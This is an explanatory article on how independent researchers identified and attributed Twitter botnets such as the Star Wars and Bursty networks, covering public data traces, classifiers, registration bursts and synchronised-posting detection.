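# Twitter botnets found by independent researchers: how they were identified and attributed

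## What a Twitter botnet is and what outsiders can see of it

A Twitter botnet is a set of automated accounts on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) controlled by one person or organisation. Operators have used botnets to send spam, sell followers, push hashtags into the trending topics and make a political opinion look more popular than it is. Twitter found and removed many botnets itself, but since about 2010 people without access to its internal records have found others from data that any visitor or programmer could collect. The early political cases were small. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces the political use of such accounts to a small network that smeared a candidate in a 2010 special election in Massachusetts. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter* (Echeverria and Zhou, 2017) reports a much larger botnet of more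 than 350,000 accounts.

University teams, such as Echeverria and Zhou's at University College London, have done much of this research. Nonprofits such as the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, also do it, as do security researchers at firms or on their own. All of them are independent in the sense that they work outside the platform, but they may have other ties. For example, two of the five case studies in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) used data from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

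### Bots, operators and sockpuppets

A bot is an account whose posts or other actions come wholly or partly from software. Researchers disagree about how much automation is required. *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects definitions that range from any account under software control to programs that post automatically, talk with humans and imitate them. Its own definition requires only that an account be "automated enough" to post or interact. An account whose owner schedules a week of posts in advance is partly automated. Researchers call half-automated accounts "cyborgs", but as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out, nobody has settled how much automation makes a human-run account a cyborg.

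The older meaning of "botnet", from computer security, is a network of malware-infected computers that a stranger controls remotely, often to send junk email or flood a website with traffic. A Twitter botnet doesn't need infected computers, because its operator can register the accounts and run them all from one ordinary computer. The two can overlap. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) cites research on malware botnets that communicate through their own social media accounts.

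The operator is whoever runs the accounts. Security papers often call the operator a "botmaster". The sponsor is whoever orders or pays for the activity. If a singer buys 10,000 followers, the singer is the sponsor and the shop that supplies them is the operator.

A sockpuppet is a false persona that a human runs by hand, often one of many, though usage of this term varies too. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of comment sections, counts any account whose owner has at least one other, even if the owner deceives no one. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) also requires the owner to use the accounts during the same period, which excludes people who return under a new name after a ban. Journalists have often ignored the difference between sockpuppets and bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that press coverage of "Russian bots" grouped automated accounts with manually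 controlled ones.

Some harmless accounts also meet these definitions. An account that automatically posts the forecast for Leeds every morning is a bot. If its developer runs a copy for each of 200 towns, the set is technically a botnet, even though it deceives nobody.

A fan club whose members all post one hashtag at midnight involves no automation and no single controller, although it looks suspicious. *Parasocial diffusion* (2021), a study of how Korean pop fans spread health messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, found three ordinary fan accounts among the ten most prominent in the conversation. The study treats their presence as a sign of bottom-up coordination, like that of grassroots movements.

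One person can also type every post on fifty accounts, each with its own name and photograph. That person fully controls the accounts and deceives readers about who is behind them, but a program that searches for automation could miss all fifty.

### Four separate questions

Four questions distinguish these cases: whether the accounts are automated, whether one controller runs them, who that controller is, and whether the accounts changed what anyone thought or did. Answering one does not settle the others. Pacheco and colleagues looked for groups of accounts with unexpectedly similar behaviour. In three of their case studies, bot scores, which rate how automated an account looks, were also available. In two of those three, most accounts in the suspicious groups had low, human-like scores.

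Many of the terms in use imply answers to these questions. Echeverria and Zhou define a botnet as a collection of bots with the same properties and the same botmaster, so the word implies both automation and common control. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues compare the terms that platforms introduced for their own purposes. Facebook's "coordinated inauthentic behavior", from 2018, covered people who worked together to mislead others about who they were, with or without software. Twitter's "information operation", from the same year, applied only to activity reliably attributed to a government or a state-linked actor. Its "coordinated harmful activity", from 2021, required harm. Twitter's removal of an information operation therefore doesn't establish that bots were involved.

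The term "coordination" also needs care, because outsiders can measure it only as accounts behaving more alike than independent users would be expected to. The fan club's accounts fit that description too.

### The public traces

A program that requests a post from Twitter receives much more data than the text. X's *Tweet object*, a documentation page for programmers, lists dozens of fields, and researchers have used a handful of them as evidence of botnets.

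Every account has a number that stays the same when the owner changes the handle, the name after the @ sign. For years Twitter issued these numbers roughly in order, from a range that ended at 2³², about 4.3 billion, so a smaller number meant an older account (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017, *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*). Accounts that an operator registered in one batch had numbers close together, and a researcher could work through all the accounts registered in a given few weeks. According to X's *So what is Snowflake?*, the company's newer numbers have 64 bits and combine a timestamp, a "worker number" for the process that issued them and a sequence number. Twitter also gives out the account's creation date as a separate field.

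Another field shows which application sent the post, such as the iPhone app or the website. A rare application narrows a search considerably. In Echeverria and Zhou's random sample of users, only 0.02% of posts came from the app for Windows phones. Twitter stopped displaying this field publicly in December 2022, though a user quoted in Newsweek's *Twitter Nixes Key Feature After Elon Musk Caught Slamming Apple Via iPhone* could still read it in the data that programs receive. X still listed the field in its reference for programmers three years later.

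Location tags are weak evidence of where a post was sent from. The user or the application reports the coordinates, so a script can send any point on Earth. Few real users attach coordinates, and *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013) reported them on about 1% of posts. The location in a profile is free text and need not be a real place. Twitter's own developer account listed 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.

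In November 2025 X began showing the country where an account is based, along with its join date and username changes. Human Rights Watch criticised the change as a danger to dissidents in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). The labels are also unreliable. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that three NBC journalists were labelled as based in places they had only visited. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told Michigan Public that the labels can add evidence about accounts already under suspicion.

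The text of a post includes its hashtags, links and mentions of other users. Identical sentences across accounts are the obvious thing to look for, but shared oddities such as a word cut off in the middle or five hashtags in the same order can be more telling. Each post also shows the time it was posted, to the second, so a researcher can work out how regularly an account posts, when it falls silent and how soon it posts after another account.

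Outsiders can see who follows whom, and accounts that pad one another's follower counts form a dense cluster. Replies identify the post and the account they answer. Reposts, which Twitter called retweets, contain the original post, but if B reposts A and C then reposts B's repost, the record for C points only to A, so an outsider cannot see that C got it from B.

The traces that would settle most questions of common control, such as internet addresses and sign-in emails, stay with the platform.

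### Samples and searches

Researchers gather these fields through the API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs request data from the platform and was free to use until 2023. Their results depend on how they query it.

One way researchers collect posts is by keyword. *Variation across Scales* (2020) describes the two tools for this, a search function that reached back only seven days and a filtered stream that delivered matching posts as they appeared. For their study of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues collected posts with about two dozen hashtags in six languages. This method can find only networks that post about a subject the researcher has thought of.

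Twitter also offered a stream of roughly 1% of all public posts. *When is it Biased?* (2014) compared it with the complete feed and found that it behaved like a random sample, which the filtered stream did not always do. But because the stream sampled posts, busy accounts dominated it. An account that posts ten times in its life has about a 10% chance of ever appearing in a 1% stream. Operators could also manipulate the stream by timing their bots' posts, and Echeverria and Zhou cite research in which up to 82% of those posts were included.

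In early 2015, the researchers sampled accounts by giving every ID number up to 2³² a 1% chance of selection. They kept the users whose interface language was English and downloaded up to 3,200 recent posts from each. The sample contained 6 million users and 843 million posts, and a nearly silent account was as likely to be included as a celebrity's. Twitter's newer 64-bit IDs have made this method mostly impractical. The new range is about four billion times larger and almost all of it is empty, so a random number will hardly ever match an account.

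### Classifiers and how to score them

Nobody can read 843 million posts. Researchers therefore train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort accounts into bots and humans. Echeverria and Zhou trained one on the words used by 3,000 accounts from their botnet, which posted fragments of Star Wars novels, and by 9,000 other users. They repeatedly held back a tenth of the accounts, trained on the rest and tested on the part held back. Together the tests gave these counts:

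| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars bots | 2,996 | 4 | 3,000 |
| Real users | 13 | 8,987 | 9,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, here 2,996 out of 3,009, or 99.6%. Recall is the share of all the bots that the classifier flagged, here 2,996 out of 3,000, or 99.9%. Either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A program that flags every account on Twitter, for example, has perfect recall but low precision. In several of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues favored precision. They kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of the links between accounts, accepting that they would miss some coordinated accounts so that they would accuse fewer innocent ones.

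Both figures depend on the labels. Ground truth, meaning labels known to be right from some source other than the method under test, is scarce. Echeverria and Zhou labelled the bots by inspecting them. They found the real users by starting from one person they knew to be real and moving outward through four levels of friends, reasoning that real people mostly follow real people. This is sensible, but it does not guarantee that all 9,000 were human. Doubt about the labels hardly matters for a botnet this peculiar, but it matters a good deal for classifiers meant to catch bots of every kind, because most are trained on the judgements of human coders, and Gorwa and Guilbeault report that humans are not particularly good at spotting bots. High precision in a test where one account in four is a bot is also weak evidence of high precision on a platform where such bots are much rarer.

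### From likeness to a single controller

A classifier of this kind judges accounts one at a time. To claim that a thousand of them belong to one operator takes a further argument, and most of the published cases rest on some version of this one:

1. The accounts share a trait.
2. Independent users would rarely share it.
3. No innocent common cause explains it.

Therefore one controller is likely.

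Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other", and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. Inferring control from coordination requires a further premise.

Anyone with the same data can check the first premise. The second is about numbers and is hard to judge by intuition. Suppose that one user in 5,000 posts from a certain application. Twitter had about 313 million active users in 2017, so some 62,600 of them would share that trait by chance, and a list of 60,000 such accounts would not be evidence of a botnet. Researchers can build a stronger case by combining traits, such as a rare application, registration within the same three weeks and text from the same few books. However, they can multiply the probabilities together only if the traits are unrelated. For example, a phone that sold well for one summer would give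 thousands of strangers both the same application and similar registration dates.

A shared trait is stronger evidence of a botnet if it wasn't used to select the accounts and is independent of the traits that were. Echeverria and colleagues identified their second botnet mainly by when and how its accounts posted, then found that 99% of them had no followers. But accounts that stop posting within an hour of registration would have few followers anyway, so the lack of followers may not be independent evidence.

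The third premise is the hardest to defend, because it requires the researcher to think of every innocent explanation. Share buttons on news websites produce identical posts from people who don't know each other. An app called Backfire Trump posted messages to the president from its users' accounts whenever someone died by gun violence. On one day in October 2018, the hashtag method of Pacheco and colleagues placed 404 accounts that used the app in a single cluster. It is debatable whether those accounts had one controller, since the app generated the posts but did so on behalf of the accounts' owners.

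Researchers can also correctly identify a botnet but be wrong about some of the accounts in it. In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021) found users with opposing views who were closely linked by shared hashtags. They also warn that someone could make an innocent account look coordinated by building a network around it.

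## Accounts made by one program: the Star Wars and Bursty botnets

An operator who wants 300,000 accounts has to register them with a program, which applies the same settings to every account. The program runs for a few days or weeks, so the account numbers are close together. It posts through one application, because its author wrote code for only one. Its text comes from whatever source the author supplied, and when it has to make up a detail such as a location, it picks random numbers within limits the author set. Little of this is visible in a single account, but it can be detected across a hundred thousand, because people who join for their own reasons arrive on different days, use different phones and have different things to say.

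Researchers at University College London found two very large botnets from traces of this kind and published both discoveries in 2017.

### Two rectangles on a map

Echeverria and Zhou found the Star Wars botnet by accident while studying where people post from. In their 1% random sample of English-language users, about 20 million of the 843 million posts included coordinates. They divided the world into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and coloured each cell by the number of posts in it.

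Across most of the map, the density of posts followed the population. But cells with one to nine posts each filled two rectangles, one over North America and the other over Europe and northern Africa, even across seas, deserts and frozen land. Similar empty areas outside the rectangles had hardly any posts. The rectangles had sharp corners, and their sides followed lines of latitude and longitude. Human settlement doesn't have that shape. A programmer can produce it with two lines of code that pick a random latitude and a random longitude, each between a minimum and a maximum.

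The sparsely filled cells inside the rectangles contained 23,820 posts. The researchers read them and found that many were fragments from at least 11 Star Wars novels. One, from *Choices of One*, ends: "There were only ten meters #separating them now. If he could cover t". The text stops mid-word and has a hash symbol before "separating", a word nobody would use as a topic.

The published paper attributes these posts to 3,244 users. In another version, *The 'Star Wars' botnet with >350k Twitter bots* (2017), Echeverria and Zhou count 4,942 users, of whom 3,244 were bots. The second version fits their other figures better. The bots averaged about 3.4 location-tagged posts each, so 3,244 of them would have made about 11,000, less than half of the posts in the cells. The rest presumably came from real people in remote places, so a post from the middle of the sea was a reason to examine an account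 but not proof that it was a bot.

The 3,244 accounts had all of these traits:

- They posted only quotations from Star Wars novels, one to a post, often with a broken word at the beginning or end.
- The only additions were hashtags meant to attract followers, such as #teamfollowback, and hash symbols in front of random words, even "the" and "in".
- They had posted no more than 11 times, and had never reposted or mentioned anyone.
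- They had no more than 10 followers and followed no more than 31 accounts.
- Every post came from Twitter for Windows Phone.
- Their account numbers lay between 1.5 and 1.6 billion, a range that Twitter issued between 20 June and 14 July 2013.

The limits of 11, 10 and 31 look like the highest values among the bots the researchers had already found. If so, their search for the rest would have missed any bot with more than 10 followers.

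The Windows Phone label identifies an application, and any program that presents itself to Twitter as that application gets the same label, so the tweets may not have come from phones.

### Finding the rest

If a 1% sample contains 3,244 bots, the whole of Twitter should contain roughly 324,000. The narrow range of account numbers made it practical to look for them. Echeverria and Zhou collected the 14 million English-language users whose numbers fell between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. They removed everyone with too many posts, followers or accounts followed, and everyone who had posted from anything other than the Windows phone app. They then ran a classifier on the text of the remaining users' posts.

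The classifier was of a simple type called Naive Bayes, which spam filters have long used for email. It starts with some odds that an account is a bot and adjusts them for every word the account has posted:

odds after reading = odds before × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

The ratio for a word is its frequency in the bots' posts divided by its frequency in real users' posts. Suppose "jedi" is one word in 500 for the bots and one in 500,000 for real users. Each "jedi" multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 1,000. If real users write "lol" 100 times as often as the bots do, each "lol" divides those odds by 100. The method is naive because it treats words as independent of one another, although "Luke" and "Skywalker" often appear together. It therefore tends to overstate the certainty of its classifications, but with texts as different as these it rarely misclassifies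 an account.

The ratios came from the posts of the 3,000 bots and 9,000 ordinary users in the training set. Echeverria and Zhou removed very common words and all characters except letters and the hash symbol, then built a vocabulary from the 30,000 words that the bots used most and the 50,000 that the ordinary users used most. To check whether the unequal group sizes mattered, they also trained the classifier with three copies of every bot and got almost the same results.

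The near-perfect test score has two limits. The 9,000 ordinary users were a cross-section, and few of them would have tweeted much about Star Wars, so the score doesn't show how the classifier would treat a fan who quoted the novels. The classifier also wrongly flagged only 13 of the 9,000, but the same error rate among 14 million users would produce about 20,000 false accusations. This is why the other filters mattered. The Windows Phone application was so rare that requiring it would alone have removed nearly all of the 20,000.

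The search returned 356,957 accounts with 2.4 million posts between them. This was about 10% more accounts than the sample implied. A higher count is to be expected, since the map could reveal only bots with at least one post in a sparsely filled cell.

### Locations as a check

The researchers selected the 356,957 accounts by application, follower counts, registration dates and Star Wars vocabulary, so these traits cannot confirm the result.

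Location can. Neither the filters nor the classifier used it, and yet the accounts that came back had a pattern of locations unlike that of ordinary users:

| | Random users | Star Wars bots |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with at least one location-tagged post | 3.4% | 97.7% |
| Posts with a location tag | 2.3% | 49.9% |
| Tagged posts in the North American rectangle | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| Tagged posts in the European rectangle | 17.6% | 50.0% |
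| Tagged posts anywhere else | 37.1% | 38 posts |

Of the 1,209,597 posts, 38 were strays. If ordinary Star Wars fans had slipped into the results, about 37% of their tagged posts should have fallen outside the rectangles, as other people's did. On that assumption, the 38 strays correspond to about 100 tagged posts by real people. There could be more real people among the 7,912 accounts that never tagged a post, to which this check doesn't apply. Even if all of those accounts belonged to real people, the error would be about 2%.

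The researchers had found the first 3,244 bots by their location on the map, but they trained the classifier only on the bots' words. It then picked out more than 350,000 further accounts by vocabulary, and their coordinates fell within the same two rectangles. Quoting a Star Wars novel would not make a person post from inside a particular rectangle, but a program that did both would produce this combination.

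The two rectangles received 604,912 and 604,647 posts, a difference of 265. A fair coin tossed 1.2 million times would usually give a bigger difference between heads and tails. Echeverria and Zhou infer that the program picked a continent at random, with equal chances, and then picked a point within its rectangle. The program also seems to have attached locations at random, with even odds, since half of the posts had one. If so, an account with seven posts had one chance in 128 of having no location on any of them, and nearly every account should have had at least one, as was the case.

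The number of posts per account also looks artificial. Among the random users, 43% had never posted, 30% had posted more than three times and a few had posted a huge number of times. The bots' totals formed a bell curve that peaked at seven. The bots' successive location-tagged posts were also 2,064 kilometres apart on average, compared with less than 40 kilometres for the random users.

### One program and one operator

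All this would be very hard to explain without a common design. Two programmers might both think of faking locations, and might even both choose Star Wars, but they would not type the same limits for latitude and longitude. Establishing common control requires further evidence, because somebody could have written the program and sold copies to many customers, whose accounts would all share its rectangles.

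Echeverria and Zhou conclude from the timing that there was one botmaster. The accounts posted more than 150,000 times a day while registrations continued, and the whole botnet stopped posting for good when registrations ended on 14 July 2013. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team's later work showed that each bot posted only in the first few minutes after its registration. Once the program stopped making accounts, the posts would have stopped too. The registrations could have all stopped together because a single operator had made enough accounts, or because a change at Twitter blocked the program for everyone who had a copy.

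The links between the accounts are better evidence. The bots had 733,000 followers, counting a follower once for each bot it followed, and 91% of these were other Star Wars bots. About a third of the 1.8 million accounts they followed, counted the same way, were also in the botnet. Bots of this kind made up about one in a thousand of Twitter's active users, so they can't have followed one another this often by picking accounts at random. The simplest explanation is that the program had a list of its own accounts, which customers with separate copies would not have shared. Some of the bots might have followed one another by accident, if the program followed anyone who posted #teamfollowback.

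Four accounts outside the botnet also had large numbers of the bots as followers, between 11,946 and 15,955 each. Echeverria and Zhou think the operator had probably sold followers to them, which would suggest that one business supplied its customers from a single stock of bots. But the shared follows could also have an innocent explanation. Cola, Mazza and Tesconi (2023) point out in *Twitter Newcomers* that Twitter suggested accounts to follow during registration, which would lead new users to make some of the same choices.

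A single operator is still the best explanation, because it accounts for the dates and the links as well as the design, but the evidence for it is not as strong as the evidence for a single program.

### The Bursty botnet

The Star Wars bots were discovered without using the habit of posting only in the first minutes after registration. Once Echeverria and colleagues noticed this habit, they searched for it. They defined a "bursty" user as one who posted at least three times in the first hour after registration and never again, and counted such users across the full range of account numbers.

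The Star Wars bots appeared as a cluster of spikes between user IDs 1.5 and 1.6 billion, which showed that the search could find a known botnet. A much more prominent cluster appeared between 500 and 535 million, among accounts created in February and March 2012. The researchers read some of these accounts and found that many had posted nothing except a link, a mention of another user or both. Many of the links led to blocked websites.

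They then retrieved about 21 million users in that range and looked for accounts with four traits:

- registration in February or March 2012, with a number between 500 and 535 million;
- at least three posts, all in the first hour;
- no application other than "Mobile Web", which accounted for about 1% of ordinary users' posts;
- posts that consisted mostly of a link, a mention or both.

More than 500,000 accounts fitted the definition, which allowed them an hour, but almost all had finished within two minutes. Some people also join Twitter, try a few posts and leave for good, and they provided a natural comparison group. They appeared at a low, almost constant rate throughout. The spikes rose far above that rate, and nearly all the accounts in them met the full definition.

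The Bursty accounts stood out because they posted in a quick run and then never again, and because their registrations were concentrated in a few weeks. Silence alone would have been a poor criterion, since many new accounts don't post. When Cola and colleagues followed half a million new accounts in 2020, 65% posted nothing in their first 21 days.

The botnet made 2.8 million spam posts, fewer than five per account, and 97.6% of them contained a link. The accounts had almost no followers, so the program got people's attention by mentioning them in posts, which made Twitter notify them. The bots mentioned over 1.3 million different users.

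The operator also disguised the links with shorteners such as TinyURL, which can create any number of different short addresses that forward to the same page. Readers couldn't tell from a short address where it led. More than 99.9% of the links in the botnet's posts were unique, so a filter that looked for the same link in many posts would have found almost nothing.

The researchers got past the disguise by following the links to their final destinations. TinyURL accounted for 1.18 million of the links, and 99.9% of these led either to a page that TinyURL had already blocked or to a known phishing site, which imitated a trustworthy page to collect personal data. The researchers could use the content of the pages to assign the vast majority of all the botnet's links to two spam campaigns.

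The definition did not include the destinations, so their convergence is strong evidence that the accounts worked for the same campaigns. It is slightly weaker evidence of a single operator, because a spam business can pay several people to promote the same page. Together with the single application, the two-minute lifespan and the shared registration dates, it makes several independent spammers unlikely. Echeverría and colleagues called central control almost certain and wrote that they had tracked down the alleged botmaster. *Full Cycle Analysis of a Large-Scale Botnet Attack on Twitter* (Besel, Echeverría and Zhou, 2018) followed the attack further.

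Echeverria and colleagues report clicks on over 61% of the posted links that led to a phishing campaign. Some of those clicks may have come from security scanners, and people who reached a phishing page may have left without typing anything.

Twitter caught part of this botnet without the researchers' help. When they collected the accounts again in September 2016, a year after the first collection, about 300,000 had gone. Those they checked had been suspended. The final count of 500,000 covered only the accounts still online, so the original botnet must have had about 800,000. One entire spike of registrations, with ID numbers between 520 and 525 million, had disappeared, while the spikes on either side remained. Twitter may have recognised that one batch of accounts was related and missed its connection to the others. The suspensions support the view that the accounts were abusive, but Twitter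 didn't publish its reasons, so they can't confirm that one person ran them.

Twitter had left the Star Wars bots alone for more than three years, but seems to have removed them after Echeverria and Zhou published their findings. Most of the remaining Bursty bots were still online when the second paper appeared, and it advised other researchers to hurry if they wanted to collect them.

### Why detectors missed them

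Other researchers had been building bot detectors for years, and some reported accuracy above 99%. These programs mostly examined one account at a time for traits that bots were thought to share, such as heavy posting, repetitive text, many links and mentions, or following many accounts. The Star Wars bots had none of these traits. They posted random quotations from novels, which seldom repeated and which a test for machine-made language would not flag. Some of the accounts had profile pictures. The Bursty bots did post links and mentions, but they posted only a handful and had hardly any connections to analyse.

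Echeverria and Zhou suggest that the operator designed the Star Wars bots to evade known detection methods. The operator may not have had that aim, because somebody who just wanted a large stock of cheap accounts would also have made them post a few times and stop.

The bots had posted too little for Botometer, a widely used public tool, to score them reliably. Botometer scores accounts from 0 for human to 1 for bot and, according to Cola and colleagues, needs at least 20 posts for a reliable score. No Star Wars bot had more than 11, and every Bursty bot had fewer than 20. In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) ran Botometer on a random sample of up to 1,000 Bursty bots. Only 2.75% scored above 0.5, and the average was 0.04, which would normally indicate a human.

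The same study tested how well a detector identifies bots from a botnet that is missing from its training data. The researchers trained a classifier on up to 500 accounts from each of more than a dozen kinds of bot, leaving one kind out, and then tested it on that kind. They repeated this 100 times. With the Star Wars bots left out, the classifier caught 62% of them on average, though the result varied widely from run to run. When the researchers added just 16 Star Wars bots to the training data, it caught about 99%, which suggests that a detector can learn to recognize a botnet quickly once someone has found a few of its accounts.

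The classifier did much better on the Bursty bots, catching 98% of them even though it had not been trained on any. The result involved some hindsight, because one of the classifier's inputs was the number of seconds between an account's registration and its last post. The researchers included this measure to catch accounts that post immediately and then go silent, and they cite the two botnets as the known examples.

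The original discovery required a person to look at the data. Echeverria and Zhou argue that a computer would have had difficulty noticing the rectangles, especially as they showed up only where posts were sparse. A program could easily have counted posts from the open sea, but nobody had a reason to write one. Once a person had seen the rectangles, the researchers could identify the bots by reading their posts, because the theme was easy to recognise. If the operator had drawn on a thousand unrelated books, the researchers would still have seen the rectangles but had no obvious way to separate the bots from other accounts.

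The researchers didn't expect to be as lucky again. An operator who read the paper would learn to leave out the location tags and take text from many sources. The operator could also easily have the accounts post for longer than two minutes.

### Registration dates in other cases

A burst of registrations is the most widely used signature from these two cases, and also one of the easiest to misread. Mannocci and colleagues list four studies that treat it as a sign of inauthentic accounts.

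Much depends on how many other people joined at the same time. Cola and colleagues used the timestamps in Twitter's newer account numbers to find new accounts. They generated 1,000 plausible numbers every second and checked whether each one existed on Twitter. Between 15 April and 1 May 2020, they found 510,841 new accounts, on average 16 seconds after registration. They conservatively estimated that 120,000 people or programs registered every day.

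At that rate, a shared registration date is very weak evidence that accounts are connected. Even two accounts made nine seconds apart would have about a dozen unrelated accounts registered between them. Short gaps become informative when the accounts already have something else in common. For example, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Japanese-language X, found a median gap of 8.9 seconds between the registrations of accounts it had already identified as coordinated.

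News also brings people to Twitter in waves, so a researcher who knew only when accounts were created might mistake them for a botnet. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri et al., 2022) studied users who discussed the war in Ukraine and users who discussed the French presidential election. Both groups had a peak of new accounts around 26 April 2022, just after Elon Musk announced the deal to buy Twitter.

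Sometimes the accounts do have a common origin, but researchers are wrong about whose they are. In 2016 the website Sadbottrue announced that it had found a botnet of 3 million accounts, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Botnet of 3 Million Twitter Accounts Remains Undetected for Years*. All the accounts were created on 17 April 2014, and their names ran in sequence from @sfa_2000000000 to @sfa_2002999999, each containing the account's own number. Those numbers fell in a block of about 168 million that ordinary users had never received. Sadbottrue's editor argued that only somebody with high-level access at Twitter could have reserved such a block, and inferred that an insider was helping the botnet.

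A more mundane explanation is that the accounts belonged to Twitter. Echeverria and colleagues found the same numbers in their own data and describe those near 2 billion as reserved by the company. Ordinary registrations resumed at 2,147,483,653, which is five more than 2³¹. Many programs store whole numbers in a format that can't hold 2³¹ or anything larger, so Twitter's engineers would have had good reason to prepare for that point and to want test accounts nearby. This explanation fits the facts without a conspiracy, but it remains an inference because Twitter had not commented when SecurityWeek published its article.

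The absence of a burst doesn't rule out a botnet either. Within 21 days, Twitter suspended almost a quarter of the accounts that Cola and colleagues were tracking, yet these had arrived at a steady pace. An operator can register a few accounts every day, or hijack existing ones instead. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) examined two sets of accounts that sold reposts on the black market. In one set, 3,750 accounts, or 70% of the total, were registered on four days in October 2013. The other set showed no bulk registration, and the study concluded that these were more likely ordinary people's accounts that had been hijacked. If so, only their behaviour after the takeover would connect them.

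## Accounts that act alike: timing, sequences and shared content

Accounts that an operator bought, hijacked or registered slowly over a year may have nothing in common in their profiles. But if one program or one set of instructions drives them, they tend to act at the same moments, in the same order or with the same material, and outsiders can look for these patterns.

### Why researchers began to compare accounts

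Early detectors judged accounts one at a time, and operators responded by making accounts that were harder to detect. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) cites an experiment in which hundreds of experienced users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

*Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes a newer kind of bot, used in the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. One of the losing candidates hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photograph, a short biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few times a day, mostly quotations from famous people. Whenever the candidate posted, all the accounts reposted the message within minutes. Each profile on its own would have looked like a real supporter's, and the coordination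 was visible only in a list of everyone who reposted the candidate, with the times.

Classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of bot, as the Star Wars bots showed. In *Don't @ Me*, a 2018 study from the security company Duo, Wright and Anise trained a model that was about 98% accurate on the kinds of bot it had learned from. When they trained it only on cryptocurrency-scam bots, it recognised about half of the spam bots in another collection.

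Researchers who compare accounts with one another don't need to know in advance what a bot looks like. According to STC.UNM's *System and methods for detecting bots real-time*, a patent on a detector from the University of New Mexico, sellers of bot activity avoid attention by having 1,000 accounts post ten times a day instead of one account 10,000 times. This makes each account's activity look modest, but it also gives researchers more accounts to compare. A thousand accounts form almost 500,000 pairs, any of which could reveal two accounts doing the same thing.

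Comparing accounts can also produce errors. Cresci points out that a few loosely coordinated bots may leave too little to compare, and that tightly coordinated people may look automated.

### Posts at the same seconds

The New Mexico detector is DeBot, which Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen presented in 2016. It looks for accounts that post at almost the same times for hours. By March 2017 DeBot had collected over 730,000 accounts. With the patent's default settings, it works like this:

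1. For two hours, the program collects posts that contain chosen words, such as trending topics. It drops accounts with only one post and turns each of the others into a timeline with one slot per second.
2. It picks one timeline at random as a reference and measures how closely every other timeline correlates with it, at shifts of up to 20 seconds either way. It sorts the accounts into 5,000 buckets by the results. Two accounts with the same timeline will correlate equally well with any reference, so they keep landing in the same buckets. Accounts that do this often enough become suspects.
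3. For another two hours it records everything the suspects do, then drops any with fewer than ten actions.
4. It compares the remaining suspects pair by pair, groups those that match almost perfectly and clears the rest.

The second step greatly reduces the work, because a million accounts form about half a trillion pairs. In one run, the program took nine and a half hours to collect a million accounts. The buckets reduced them to 24,000 suspects, and the final comparison left 1,485 accounts in 93 groups.

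The final comparison uses dynamic time warping, which lets two timelines stretch slightly to fit each other. Suppose one account posts 0, 60, 125 and 180 seconds after the start, and another posts at 3, 68, 127 and 191 seconds. No two posts fall in the same second, and no single shift lines them all up, because the second account lags by 3, 8, 2 and 11 seconds. A program that sends the same command to both accounts could easily produce these lags, since servers and networks cause uneven delays. Time warping pairs each post with its counterpart and treats the timelines as a match if no lag exceeds the 20-second limit.

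This tolerance makes accidental matches more likely, but they would still be very rare if people posted at random. If two strangers each post ten times at random moments in the same two hours, the chance that all their posts pair off within 20 seconds of each other is roughly one in 10¹⁶. Even half a trillion pairs of accounts should not produce one such match.

In *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* (2017), Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen checked accounts that the program had flagged over 16 days. Twelve weeks later, Twitter had suspended about 45% of them. Botometer, then called BotOrNot, rated 59% as more likely bots than not. The researchers also hired people online to compare fifty random pairs of flagged accounts, and reported that 94% of the synchronised posts shared the same kind of text, links, authors or language. These workers judged whether the accounts were alike, so their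 answers don't establish that software ran the accounts.

Thousands of people post at about the same time when they react to the same goal or the same line in a debate. *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities* (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2017) tries to allow for this with a formula in which *q* is the probability that one user acts when another does. The probability of *n* matching posts in a row is then *qⁿ*. With *q* at 0.25 and *n* at 40, it is about 10⁻²⁴, so small that a billion users would almost certainly produce no accidental match. But this depends on *q* being low and on each post being independent. If *q* is 0.9 for two fans following the same broadcast, the probability of 40 matches is 1.5%, and one such pair in 68 would look like bots.

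On two consecutive days in April 2016, the system flagged about 12,000 accounts, compared with an average of 1,500 a day. Most of the accounts supported One Direction, 5 Seconds of Summer or Fifth Harmony, and a music awards show was holding an online fan vote for its best "fan army" prize. Chavoshi and colleagues concluded that somebody had used bots to publicise the award, to vote, or both. Real fans posting as fast as they could might also explain the spike. With 20 seconds of slack, two people who each post every ten seconds will always have posts close enough to match.

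Very regular bots cause a similar problem. The patent describes a group of 2,427 accounts that each posted every one or two seconds. No person does that for hours, so the accounts were automated. But any two accounts that post every second are synchronised, whoever runs them, so their timing doesn't show that they have the same operator. The system also merges two groups if they share even one account, which could combine bots run by different operators.

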